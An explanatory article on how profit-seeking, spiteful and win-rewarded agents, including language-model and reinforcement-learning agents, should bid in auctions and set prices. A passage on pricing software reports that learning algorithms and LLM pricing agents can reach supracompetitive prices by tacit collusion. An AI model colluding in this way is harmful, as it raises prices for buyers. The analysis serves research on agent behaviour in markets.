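# How language-model and algorithmic agents bid in auctions and markets

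## What would an agent that only wants profit bid?

An auction is a sale in which buyers name prices and a known rule determines who gets the item and what the winner pays. Software now does much of the bidding that people used to do. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, name automatic bidding for online advertisements and high-speed trading in financial markets as prominent examples. Researchers have begun to test such software in the auction and pricing games that economists long used to study human volunteers. To judge whether a program bids too much or colludes, they usually compare its bids with those of an agent that cares only about its own profit, and not about the pleasure of winning or how its rivals fare.

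### Formats and values

In a first-price auction every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Governments often award public contracts and mining leases this way. A second-price auction runs the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a clock auction the price rises step by step and bidders drop out until one is left, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. (Names vary. Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, calls the rising-price version the Japanese auction, and some economists keep "clock auction" for the Dutch flower sales, where the price falls until somebody accepts it.)

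A bidder's value is what the item is worth to that bidder. With private values, each bidder knows its own value, and learning what others think would not change it. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows exactly how much. The winner's surplus is its value minus the price, and a loser who pays nothing has a surplus of zero.

Most of what follows uses one example. Two bidders have private values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Our bidder's value is 0.4, and it knows nothing about the rival's value beyond that range. It is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average surplus, so it values a sure 0.1 the same as a 50% chance of 0.2.

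### Second-price and clock auctions

In the second-price auction our bidder should bid exactly 0.4, which is what the item is worth to it. The economist William Vickrey proved the general result in 1961, and Klemperer sets out the argument case by case. If our bidder bids 0.5 instead and the rival bids below 0.4, our bidder still wins and pays the rival's bid. If the rival bids above 0.5, our bidder still loses. The higher bid changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 0.4 and 0.5, and then our bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth.

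Bidding below value doesn't help either. Bidding 0.3 instead of 0.4 changes the result only when the rival bids between those amounts, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, so lowering the bid gains nothing. Game theorists call bidding one's value a dominant strategy because it is best however the others bid.

The clock auction leads to the same place. Our bidder stays in until the price reaches 0.4 and then quits.

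A slightly wrong bid reduces profit only a little, though. Against a rival who bids its own value, our bidder earns an average surplus of 0.08 per auction by bidding 0.4 and 0.075 by bidding 0.5. The overbid changes the result in only one auction in ten, so an agent that learns only from its results gets very weak evidence that 0.5 is a mistake.

### First-price auctions

A bidder that values the item at 0.4 gains nothing by bidding 0.4 in a first-price auction, because if it wins, it pays the item's full value. To profit, it has to bid less. Lowering the bid increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning, so the best bid depends on how the rival bids.

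Suppose the rival bids half its value. Its bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b. Our bidder's average surplus is (0.4 − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = 0.2, half its value. So the best reply to a rival who bids half its value is to do the same. When both bidders do this, neither can gain by changing its bid, so bidding half of value is the equilibrium.

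With n bidders, the same reasoning gives a bid of (n−1)/n of the bidder's value. If each of the n−1 rivals bids that fraction of its own value, the chance of beating all of them with a bid of b is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value v therefore maximises (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹. Setting the derivative to zero gives (n−1)(v − b) = b, so b = (n−1)v/n. Our bidder should offer 0.32 with five bidders and 0.36 with ten, because more competition leaves less room to bid below value.

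Our bidder's first-price bid of 0.2 equals what it would expect to pay on winning a second-price auction. If it has the higher value, the rival's value is below 0.4 and averages 0.2. Our bidder's average surplus is 0.08 in both formats, and the seller collects one third on average in both. This is an example of what economists call revenue equivalence.

The first-price answer depends on more assumptions than the second-price one. A bidder who knew that its rival never bid above 0.1 should bid just over 0.1, not 0.2. A bidder who dislikes risk will bid more than the formula gives, giving up some profit per win for a better chance of winning.

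### What counts as overbidding

Overbidding means bidding above the equilibrium bid of a risk-neutral profit maximiser. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compare people and language models with the same benchmarks, which are the bidder's value in second-price and clock auctions and (n−1)/n of that value in first-price auctions, where n is the number of bidders. The table shows what several bids would earn our bidder when the rival makes the equilibrium bid for each format, with a lost auction counted as zero.

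| Bid (value is 0.4) | Second-price: chance of winning | Second-price: average surplus | First-price: chance of winning | First-price: average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.060 | 40% | **0.080** |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.075 | 60% | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 40% | **0.080** | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.075 | 100% | −0.100 |

A bid of 0.3 is an overbid in the first-price auction and an underbid in the second-price auction. The first-price overbidder still makes money whenever it wins, but less than it could. An agent that overbids in the second-price auction by bidding 0.5 sometimes buys at a loss.

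An overbid is weaker evidence of a motive other than profit in a first-price auction than in a second-price one. With private values, no belief about rivals or attitude to risk makes it profitable to bid above value in a second-price auction, so an agent that does so has either made a mistake or is pursuing something other than its own profit, such as a worse result for the rival. In a first-price auction, a bid of 0.3 might also be a mistake, but it might equally come from caution or from an accurate guess that the rival bids high.

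A bid above value can still maximise profit. In a third-price auction, a laboratory format in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, the equilibrium bid with n bidders is (n−1)/(n−2) times the bidder's value. With five bidders, a profit maximiser whose value is 0.4 bids about 0.53.

### Common values and the winner's curse

When an item has a common value, a bidder can overbid while believing it is being careful. In the standard example, an oil lease, each company commissions its own survey, the surveys disagree, and the company with the most optimistic one tends to bid highest. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) explains that winning is bad news, because the winner learns that the other estimates were lower. A company that doesn't allow for this when it bids can pay more than the lease is worth, which economists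 call the winner's curse.

Suppose the 0.4 in the running example is our bidder's private signal rather than its value, and the item is worth the average of the two bidders' signals. (This is a simple case of a model that Klemperer solves.) Before the auction, our bidder expects the rival's signal to be 0.5, so it estimates that the item is worth 0.45. But it will win only if the rival's signal is below 0.4. In those cases the rival's signal averages 0.2, so the item is worth 0.3 on average. If both bidders ignore this and bid their raw estimates in a second-price auction, our bidder pays an average of 0.35 when it wins, for an item worth 0.3 on average.

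The remedy is to work out the bid as though one had already won. In the second-price auction, our bidder's equilibrium bid is what the item would be worth if the rival's signal tied with its own, which is 0.4. In the first-price auction, the equilibrium bid is 0.2. These happen to match the private-value bids, but they take harder reasoning to reach. A clock auction with three or more bidders makes that reasoning easier, because each rival that drops out reveals something about its signal while the remaining bidders can still act on it.

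### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and tacit collusion

Sellers who compete on price face a similar problem in reverse. Much of the research on pricing software uses a small market with two sellers, where the cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them, and some customers buy nothing. In the usual version, each unit costs 1.00 to make. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. When both sellers charge the competitive price, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would choose.

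Under this market's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.22 per potential customer at the competitive price and about 0.34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller stays at the monopoly price of 1.93, the other can earn 0.41 by cutting its price to about 1.65, which leaves the first with 0.19. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other, so the monopoly price does not hold in a single round.

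A high price can hold if the sellers meet repeatedly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the argument for a simpler market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Two sellers who share the monopoly profit each get half of it every round. A seller that undercuts gets the whole profit once, then nothing, because a price war follows. If a seller values a euro in the next round at δ euros today, sharing is at least as profitable as undercutting when ½ × (1 + δ + δ² + …) is at least 1, or equivalently when δ is at least one half. With three sellers the threshold rises to two thirds, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting.

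Tacit collusion occurs when competitors reach prices or bids that favour them as a group, without agreement or communication. Prices above the competitive level are called supracompetitive, and researchers commonly report how far they have risen from the competitive price towards the monopoly price. In the two-seller market, a price of 1.70 is halfway between the two. When buyers collude in an auction, they bid less, which lowers the price, whereas overbidding raises it. If both bidders in the first-price example offered almost nothing, the seller's average revenue would drop from one third to almost zero.

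Economists disagree about what counts as collusion. For Ivaldi and colleagues, it involves a threat, since each firm holds back from competing because it expects retaliation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a looser definition for software, which includes any supracompetitive results that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. This definition is much easier to test, because researchers can observe prices but usually cannot observe threats. However, it also includes agents that charge too much only because they have not yet learned that a lower price would be more profitable.

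### Three kinds of agent

The agents in these experiments differ in where their goal comes from and in how they pursue it.

Trial-and-error learners start out knowing nothing about the market. They try different bids or prices and come to favour those that have earned good profits. The best-studied is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's worth, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning methods are widely used to bid on advertising space, although *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization* (2025) notes that they can be unstable to train and slow to adapt. Their use in pricing is harder to establish because, as Adams, Liu and Miller point out in a Kansas City Fed bulletin, *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*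 (2026), firms do not publicly report whether they price with AI. Economists count job advertisements instead. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that, by this measure, AI jobs grew from 0.12% of American pricing jobs in 2010 to 3% in 2025. The count covers all AI pricing, not just trial-and-error learners.

Advertising autobidders bid on an advertiser's behalf across a long run of auctions. The advertiser sets a budget, a minimum return on spending, or both, and the autobidder buys as much value as it can within those limits. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, describe online advertising as increasingly dominated by these systems. They suggest that the arrangement suits firms that fix their budgets in advance and cannot say what a click is worth in money. Because an autobidder does not maximise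 profit, it can bid well above an item's value. Suppose the running example becomes a long series of second-price auctions for slots worth 0.4 each, against the same rival, and the only requirement is that total value cover total spending. The autobidder's best constant bid is then 0.8, twice the value. It wins four auctions in five at an average price of 0.4, which leaves no surplus. This is overbidding by the definition above, even though the autobidder is following the advertiser's instructions.

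Language-model agents receive their goal in words. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, the instructions make it the top priority to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". Each round, the model also receives its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices with its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then replies with a price. It doesn't receive the demand formula, and it needs no training in the market before it starts, whereas a Q-learner needs a lot. Shah and colleagues likewise give each bidder a value and one instruction, to maximise expected profit. Commercial use is recent. Fish and colleagues list adopters of generative-AI pricing tools, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu.

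## How does spite change the best bid?

In auction theory, a spiteful bidder is willing to give up some of its own profit to reduce a rival's. The motive can be malice or commercial advantage. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, mention telecoms firms in spectrum auctions, which may gain if a rival short of cash overpays for its licences and then competes less strongly.

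The model adds one number to the standard theory, a spite weight α. The winner still gets its usual surplus, but a losing bidder gets −α times the winner's surplus. A bidder with α = 0 is an ordinary profit maximiser. With α = 0.5, a bidder would give up to 50 cents of its own profit to reduce the winner's by a dollar. With two bidders and α = 1, each cares only about the gap between its own surplus and its rival's.

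In the second-price auction from the running example, our bidder's value is 0.4 and the rival bids its own value. If our bidder bids 0.4, it earns 0.08 on average and the rival earns 0.18. Morgan and colleagues show that when α = 1, the best reply to a truthful rival is (v + 1)/2, which is 0.7 here. Raising the bid to 0.7 cuts our bidder's average surplus by 0.045, to 0.035, and the rival's by 0.135, to 0.045. Bidding one's value is no longer a dominant strategy, because a losing bid sets the price that the winner pays.

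A rival that is also spiteful won't bid its value, though, so the equilibrium takes a little more work.

### The two equilibria, step by step

We start with a first-price auction in which both bidders bid a fraction k of their values, so b = kv. Our bidder considers raising its bid by a tiny amount ε.

Raising the bid by ε costs a spiteful bidder the same as any other bidder. It wins with probability v and pays ε more when it wins, so the cost is vε. The benefit is that it now beats a rival whose value is just above its own, which happens in an extra ε/k of auctions. In each of these, the spiteful bidder gains a surplus of v − b. The rival, whose value and bid are almost the same as the spiteful bidder's, loses the same surplus, which is worth α(v − b) to the spiteful bidder. The total benefit is (1 + α)(v − b)ε/k.

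At the equilibrium bid, cost and benefit are equal, so (1 + α)(v − b)/k = v. Putting in b = kv gives (1 + α)(1 − k) = k, and therefore

b = v(1 + α)/(2 + α).

Without spite, the best bid is half the bidder's value, as before. With α = 1 it is two thirds, so our bidder offers 0.267 instead of 0.2. The bid never exceeds the bidder's value, however large α becomes.

In the second-price auction, suppose bids rise by m for every unit of value. If our bidder raises its bid by ε, the main benefit comes when it loses. The rival has the higher value with probability 1 − v, and it then pays ε more, which is worth α(1 − v)ε to our bidder. The cost comes from the extra ε/m of auctions that our bidder now narrowly wins. If b is above v, each of these wins loses b − v. It also rescues the rival from an equally bad purchase, which a spiteful bidder counts as a further loss of α(b − v). Setting benefit equal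 to cost gives

α(1 − v) = (1 + α)(b − v)/m.

So b = v + αm(1 − v)/(1 + α). The slope of this line is 1 − αm/(1 + α), and it has to equal m, which makes m = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). The equilibrium bid is

b = [(1 + α)v + α]/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1 and a value of 0.4, this is 0.6. The table gives the bids for a few other values.

| Value | First-price, α = 0 | First-price, α = 1 | Second-price, α = 0 | Second-price, α = 1 |
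|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.467 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Spite raises bids most at high values in the first-price auction and at low values in the second-price auction. In the second-price auction, a bidder whose value is 0.1 will probably lose, and its losing bid sets the price the rival pays. By overbidding, it therefore has a good chance of hurting the rival and little risk of winning by accident. No rival can have a higher value than a bidder whose value is 1, so that bidder has nothing to gain from overbidding. This pattern helps to identify spite in data, since a bidder that simply enjoyed winning would overbid by the same amount at every value.

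Spite costs the bidder money. When both bidders have α = 1 in the second-price auction, our bidder wins 40% of the time and, when it wins, pays an average of 0.467 for an item worth 0.4. It would make a small profit if it bid 0.4 against the same rival, but that would raise the rival's average surplus from 0.06 to 0.135.

### Clock auctions

With two bidders, a clock auction gives the same result as a second-price auction, and each bidder stays in until the price reaches the spiteful bid it would make in the second-price auction. The two formats differ when there are three or more bidders.

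Suppose three bidders with α = 1 have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The weakest would bid 0.467 in a sealed second-price auction, but in the clock auction it quits at 0.2. Two others are still bidding at that point, so its exit doesn't end the auction and its exit price doesn't affect what the winner pays. The bidder with a value of 0.4 is then one of the last two, so its exit will set the price. It stays in until 0.6, and the winner pays 0.6 instead of 0.4.

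This is one of many equilibria, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge, because a bidder whose exit doesn't affect the price can leave at various points without harming itself. But in every equilibrium, the price depends on how high the last two bidders go.

### What the seller earns

In a two-bidder auction, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the loser's averages 1/3. With α = 1, the seller in a first-price auction receives two thirds of the winner's value, or 4/9 on average. The seller in a second-price auction receives the loser's bid, which averages 5/9. Without spite, the seller would receive an average of 1/3 in either auction.

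With spite, the two formats therefore no longer raise the same average revenue. In the first-price auction, a spiteful bidder can hurt its rival only by winning, and then it must pay its own bid. In the second-price auction, it can also hurt its rival when it loses, because a higher losing bid raises the price the rival pays. The extra revenue comes from the bidders' profits. Each bidder's average profit falls from 1/6 without spite to 1/9 in the first-price auction and 1/18 in the second-price auction.

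Morgan and colleagues extend the ranking to any number of bidders and to other distributions of values, as long as α is at most 1. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) gives a shorter proof for the two-bidder case.

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, reach similar results with different notation. Their bidder puts a weight of 1 − a on its own profit and a on its rivals' losses. Dividing both weights by 1 − a gives the Morgan model, with α = a/(1 − a). An a of one half is therefore the same as α = 1, while a = 1 describes a completely malicious bidder that cares nothing for its own profit. Their notation makes the formulas for n bidders with uniform values tidier:

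- First-price: b = (n − 1)v/(n − a)
- Second-price: b = (v + a)/(1 + a)

In the second-price auction, the formula for the best bid doesn't include the number of bidders. A small increase in our bidder's bid matters only if all its rivals but one have lower values. Adding bidders makes that less likely, but it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss from overbidding in the same proportion, so the best bid doesn't change. In the first-price auction, competition already pushes bids close to value, so spite has less room to raise them. With five bidders and α = 1, our bidder offers 0.356, compared with 0.32 without spite.

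Brandt and colleagues find that the second-price auction earns more than the first-price auction unless bidders have no spite or are completely malicious, in which case the two earn the same. With two completely malicious bidders, the seller collects two thirds in either format, which is the winner's entire value on average. For two bidders, the gap is widest at α = 1, where it is 1/9. With five bidders and α = 1, it is 1/27. Morgan and colleagues describe the gap as shrinking as α rises, but under their formula it first grows from zero.

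### When some bidders are more spiteful than others

All of this assumes that every bidder has the same α and knows that the others do too. There is no particular reason to expect this to hold among people or among programs from different developers.

When bidders resent only some of their rivals, and each has the same number of enemies, the formulas in Chen and Kempe's *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) imply that only the average spite weight across rivals matters. If each of five bidders has α = 1 towards one rival and 0 towards the other three, everyone bids as though α were 1/4 towards all. Our bidder's second-price bid is then 0.5 instead of 0.6. Chen and Kempe also consider friends, whose surplus a loser enjoys, and in that case the first-price auction earns more.

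Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, try to solve the harder case of two bidders with different spite weights. They argue that each should use the ordinary formula but replace the true weight with an "expressed spite" weight. For bidder A this is α_A(1 − α_B)/(1 − α_A), and for bidder B the subscripts are swapped. If the true weights are 0.7 and 0.1, the expressed weights are 2.1 and 0.03, so the difference between the bidders is larger in equilibrium. In their example of a first-price auction, a mildly spiteful bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.46 and loses to a more spiteful bidder with a value of 0.7, who bids 0.53. They also report that very unequal spite can reverse the revenue ranking of the two formats. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they calculate revenue of 0.63 for the first-price auction and 0.49 for the second-price.

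These formulas are not equilibria. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the mild bidder never bids above 0.51 in the first-price auction. The spiteful bidder could therefore always win by bidding just over 0.51, but its formula gives bids as high as 0.76. In the second-price auction, the spiteful bidder never bids below 0.40, so a mild bidder with a value of zero could raise its bid from 0.03 to almost 0.40 and make its rival pay more at no risk to itself.

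The revenue reversal is therefore unproven. The item can still go to the wrong bidder in a first-price auction, because two bidders with different spite weights cannot both do best by following the same bidding rule. Once their rules differ, the bidder with the lower value will sometimes bid more. Chen and Kempe write that they do not know how to solve the first-price auction for arbitrary patterns of spite.

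### When bidders know each other's values

Bidders who meet often may have a good idea of what an item is worth to each other. A spiteful bidder can then judge more precisely which bid will hurt a rival, and auctions where some bidders are more spiteful than others become easier to analyse.

If a bidder with value v and spite weight α faces a rival with value w at price p, winning gives it v − p and losing gives it −α(w − p). It is indifferent when p = (v + αw)/(1 + α), and would rather win below that price and lose above it. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Nishimura and colleagues (2011) use an example with two bidders who value an item at 800 and 700 yen. If the stronger bidder has a spite weight of 0.3 and the weaker one 0.8, the stronger prefers to win at prices up to about 777 yen and the weaker at prices up to about 744. Any price between those two limits can be an equilibrium,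 and the stronger bidder wins. If the weights are 1 and 4, the limits become 750 and 780, and the weaker bidder wins. In general, the stronger bidder wins when the product of the two spite weights is below 1.

The theory doesn't determine which price in that range a sealed auction will produce. Sharma and Sandholm call this a bargaining problem. They argue that a clock auction resolves it in the seller's favour, because the weaker bidder can safely keep bidding until the price reaches the stronger bidder's limit.

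Nishimura and colleagues doubt that the stronger bidder would tolerate this. In their own model, bidders resent a rival only to the extent that the rival has treated them spitefully, and they will pay to retaliate. Suppose the weaker bidder bids 750 yen in a second-price auction to cut the stronger bidder's surplus from 100 yen to 50. The stronger bidder can retaliate by bidding 740. It then loses the auction and the remaining 50 yen of surplus, but the weaker bidder has to pay 740 yen for an item worth 700 to it.

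The threat of retaliation changes the equilibrium. At the strength of retaliation used in this example, the weaker bidder bids between 700 and 750, and the stronger bids one step (10 yen) higher, well below its value of 800. If the stronger bidder bid 800, the weaker could push the price up without fear of winning. Retaliation also reduces overbidding in the clock auction, where the stronger bidder sees the price pass 700 and immediately knows that the other is being spiteful.

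They then ran the auctions with people. When participants knew each other's values, the weaker bidder bid above their own value about half the time. Weaker bidders overbid more than stronger ones, and they overbid more often in the second-price auction than in the clock auction. This difference between formats supports the retaliation model, since Morgan and colleagues predict no difference with two bidders.

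When participants knew only their own values, however, the pattern disappeared, and both high-value and low-value bidders bid close to their values. This is evidence against the original spite model, which predicts that low-value bidders will overbid heavily even when they know nothing about their rival.

### Does spite explain how people bid?

Morgan and colleagues built their model to explain why people in laboratory experiments overbid in first-price and second-price auctions, but much less in clock auctions. Most economists attributed the overbidding in first-price auctions to risk aversion.

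Bids in first-price auctions alone cannot show whether bidders are spiteful or risk-averse. A common way to model risk aversion is to replace a surplus of s with s raised to a power ρ below 1. If the rival bids a fixed fraction of its value, the chance of winning with a bid of b is proportional to b, so a risk-averse bidder with value v maximises (v − b)^ρ × b and bids v/(1 + ρ). This equals the spiteful bid when ρ = 1/(1 + α), and Morgan and colleagues prove that the match holds for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. They cite an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which people facing one rival bid about 0.667 of their value. Both spite with α = 1 and risk aversion with ρ = 1/2 predict this result.

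Risk aversion can't explain bidding above value in a second-price auction, but confusion could. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, looked at who overbids and when. Groups of four people bid in three auctions, and each person's value stayed the same throughout. In the first auction they knew only their own value, in the second they also knew one rival's, and in the third they knew everyone's. They learned who had won only after all three auctions, so they couldn't learn from earlier results.

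Many second-price bids were close to value whatever the bidders knew. Some people underbid at first but did so less in later rounds, as one would expect of a mistake. Overbidding persisted, and it was strongest among people who knew that they would lose and that their bid could set the price. These bids clustered slightly below the highest value in the group, where someone who misunderstood the rules would have little reason to aim. In the first-price auctions, people overbid more when they didn't know their main competitor's value, which suggests risk aversion.

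It is hard to tell from this how spiteful the participants were. A bidder who knows that a rival values the item at 80, and expects the rival to bid 80, can bid 79 at almost no risk, so even a very small α would make that bid worthwhile.

Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, found a format in which spite and risk aversion push bids in opposite directions. In a second-price all-pay auction, the highest bidder gets the item, but both bidders pay the lower of the two bids. It resembles a strike or a price war, where both sides lose money until one gives in. A risk-averse bidder bids less than a risk-neutral one because if it loses, it pays its own bid and gets nothing. A spiteful bidder usually bids more because if it loses, its bid sets the price the winner pays. Spite lowers the equilibrium bid only at very high values. By their formula, our bidder with a value of 0.4 should bid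 0.11 if it cares only about profit and 0.40 if α is about two thirds.

They recruited 138 people for the all-pay auction and 106 for an ordinary first-price auction, and first measured each person's attitude to risk and spitefulness. Risk attitudes came from a standard series of choices between lotteries. For spite they combined three measures:

- a questionnaire, with items about things like deliberately slowing down at a checkout to annoy the next customer
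- a bidding task in which losers could raise the price the winner had paid
- a set of choices about how to divide points with another person

In the all-pay auction, people overbid at most values and underbid at the highest ones, as the spite model predicts. Fitting that model to the bids gave α = 0.664. The risk-aversion model fitted best when it assumed almost no risk aversion, so risk aversion did not help explain the bids. As expected, more spiteful people bid higher, and more risk-averse people bid lower.

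The spite explanation did much worse in first-price auctions. Neither measure predicted how much people overbid on average. In a more detailed analysis of individual bids, more spiteful people's bids rose less steeply with value, the opposite of the prediction. Risk-averse people's bids rose more steeply, as predicted.

There are other reasons to be careful with the all-pay result. The three measures of spite were barely related to one another, and the experiment shows only a correlation, since nobody was assigned to be spiteful. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2007) had also reported systematic underbidding in earlier experiments on contests of this kind.

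The fitted α also looks too high. In two of the point-division choices, a person could give up 15 points to make somebody else lose 30 in one case and 35 in the other. Anyone with α = 0.664 should have accepted both trades. Yet only 12% of participants gave up any points to hurt another person, and only 18% were spiteful even when they lost nothing by it. Perhaps competition brings out spite that a point-division task doesn't. It seems at least as likely that the fitted α partly reflects other causes of overbidding, such as confusion about an unfamiliar format.

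Risk aversion also fails to predict some bids. In third-price auctions, risk-averse people should bid less than the risk-neutral equilibrium, but Kirchkamp and Mill cite a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin in which participants bid more. On the evidence so far, risk aversion is the better explanation of overbidding in first-price auctions, and spite explains some of the overbidding in formats where a loser's bid sets the winner's price.

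Morgan and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which people bid against computers that copy human bids. If spite causes overbidding, people should overbid less against a computer than against a person, because there is nobody to resent. They should overbid equally against both if the cause is risk aversion.

Even when bidders are spiteful, a single α shared by everyone may describe their spite poorly. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm an anonymous stranger at no cost to themselves and without the stranger knowing. Most participants behaved consistently across trials, and few chose anything between no harm and the most the rules allowed.

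## What should an agent do if it is rewarded for winning or for beating rivals?

Researchers have to infer a person's spite from their bids, but a developer chooses a software agent's goal. To make the agent competitive, the developer might reward it for the number of auctions it wins, for the gap between its profit and its rivals' profits, or for finishing ahead by any margin. These similar-sounding goals call for different bids, and only the profit gap fits the spite model.

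### Rewarding wins

An agent rewarded only for its win rate should bid as much as the rules allow, because a higher bid never reduces its chance of winning and the price doesn't affect its score. If bids are capped, it should bid the cap for every item, including worthless ones.

An agent whose budget covers many auctions has a reason to be selective. Suppose it enters a long series of second-price auctions against one rival, which bids its own value. Both bidders' values are drawn afresh for each auction, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can spend an average of 0.25 per auction. Every win counts the same, so the agent should buy the cheapest items. It can do that by bidding the same amount, c, every time, because it then wins whenever the price is below c. Its spending averages c²/2 per auction, so it can afford to bid about 0.71 every time, whether the item is worth 0.1 or 0.9 to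 it.

A milder version of the goal adds a fixed bonus w to the agent's profit each time it wins. Winning at price p is then worth v + w − p, so the agent bids as a profit maximiser would if the item were worth v + w. It bids v + w in the second-price auction and, if its rival has the same bonus, v/2 + w in the first-price auction. With w = 0.1, our bidder offers 0.5 in the second-price auction and 0.3 in the first-price auction. Both bids are 0.1 higher than they would be without the bonus, and the increase is the same at every value. If a first-price rival has no bonus and bids half its value, our bidder's best bid is (v + w)/2, so the bonus raises its bid by only half as much. The seller's average revenue rises by w in both formats, whereas spite raises it more in the second-price auction.

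Morgan and colleagues consider this "love of winning" as another possible explanation of human overbidding. In a first-price auction with w = 0.1, it implies that anyone whose value is below 0.2 bids more than the item is worth, and Morgan and colleagues know of no experiment in which people do this. The model also predicts that bids start above zero and rise by half a unit for each unit of value. Holt and Sherman's participants instead bid about two thirds of their value. This evidence is about people, though, and a developer can easily add a win bonus to a program's reward.

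### Advertising autobidders

Some commercial advertising software has a goal close to win rate. Google's *About Target impression share bidding* describes a strategy in which the advertiser chooses how often its ad should appear in a given position. If the target is 65% for the top position, Google sets bids to help the ad appear there 65% of the times it could. The advertiser can also cap the bid per click. Unlike a pure win-rate agent, this one has no reason to bid more once it reaches its target. In the running example, the cheapest way to win 65% of auctions is to bid 0.65 every time, whatever the item is worth.

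Other strategies are based on what the ads achieve. Sanagavarapu, in *Use Target Impression Share to increase brand awareness*, recommends impression share for awareness. For sales or leads, advertisers can aim for as many conversions (such as purchases or sign-ups) as possible, or for a set cost per conversion. Even the option for advertisers who want more profit targets a ratio, the return on ad spending, rather than profit itself.

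In most recent research, the bidder's goal is to maximise conversion value within a budget and a cost limit, which *HOBA* (2026) states formally. *Strategy-Aware Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for LLM-based Auto-Bidding* (2026) starts from much the same problem. Economists call such bidders value maximisers, and *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) warns that auctions designed for profit maximisers may not work well for them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) notes that either the advertising platform or a third party may run the autobidder.

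In the usual model, set out in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), an autobidder uses uniform bidding, multiplying every value by the same number, k, to get its bids. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng and Mao, 2021) cites earlier work showing that this is the best an autobidder can do in second-price auctions. The rival's bid sets the price, so the bidder only decides which items to buy, and it should buy those that offer the most value per euro. A bid of k times value wins exactly the items that offer at least 1/k of value per euro. In first-price auctions, a value maximiser should bid as a profit maximiser would if all its values were higher or lower by the same percentage.

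In the running example, a budget of 0.25 per auction gives k = 4/3. The table compares this agent with one rewarded for wins and one that maximises profit, each bidding against a truthful rival in second-price auctions.

| Goal | Bid at value 0.1 | Bid at value 0.4 | Bid at value 0.7 | Auctions won | Average value won | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.333 | **0.167** |
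| Most value within budget | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 63% | **0.406** | 0.156 |
| Most wins within budget | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | **71%** | 0.354 | 0.104 |

The value maximiser gives up about 6% of the available profit, and the win counter gives up about 38%. The profit maximiser spends only 0.167 per auction and leaves the rest of its budget unspent. If the budget were much smaller, k would fall below 1 and the value maximiser would underbid. An advertiser would also bid low if it maximised the ratio of return to spending, instead of maximising total value while keeping that ratio above a minimum, because the cheapest purchases have the best ratio.

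### Rewarding the gap in profit

An agent that maximises its own profit minus the average profit of its rivals has a spite weight of 1/(n − 1) towards each of them, where n is the number of bidders. With two bidders α is 1, and with five it is 1/4. Putting these weights into the spite formulas gives simple equilibrium bids:

- First-price: b = nv/(n + 1)
- Second-price: b = (nv + 1)/(n + 1)

In the first-price auction, our bidder offers what a profit maximiser would offer if it faced one more rival. With five bidders that is 0.333, barely more than the profit maximiser's 0.32. In the second-price auction it offers 0.6 with two bidders, 0.5 with five and 0.455 with ten. The second-price bid falls because α shrinks as the number of bidders grows: with ten bidders, hurting one of the nine rivals barely changes their average. If α were fixed, the second-price bid would not depend on the number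 of bidders.

The bid therefore depends on whether the developer subtracts the rivals' average profit or their total profit. With the total, α stays at 1 however many rivals there are, and our bidder keeps offering 0.6.

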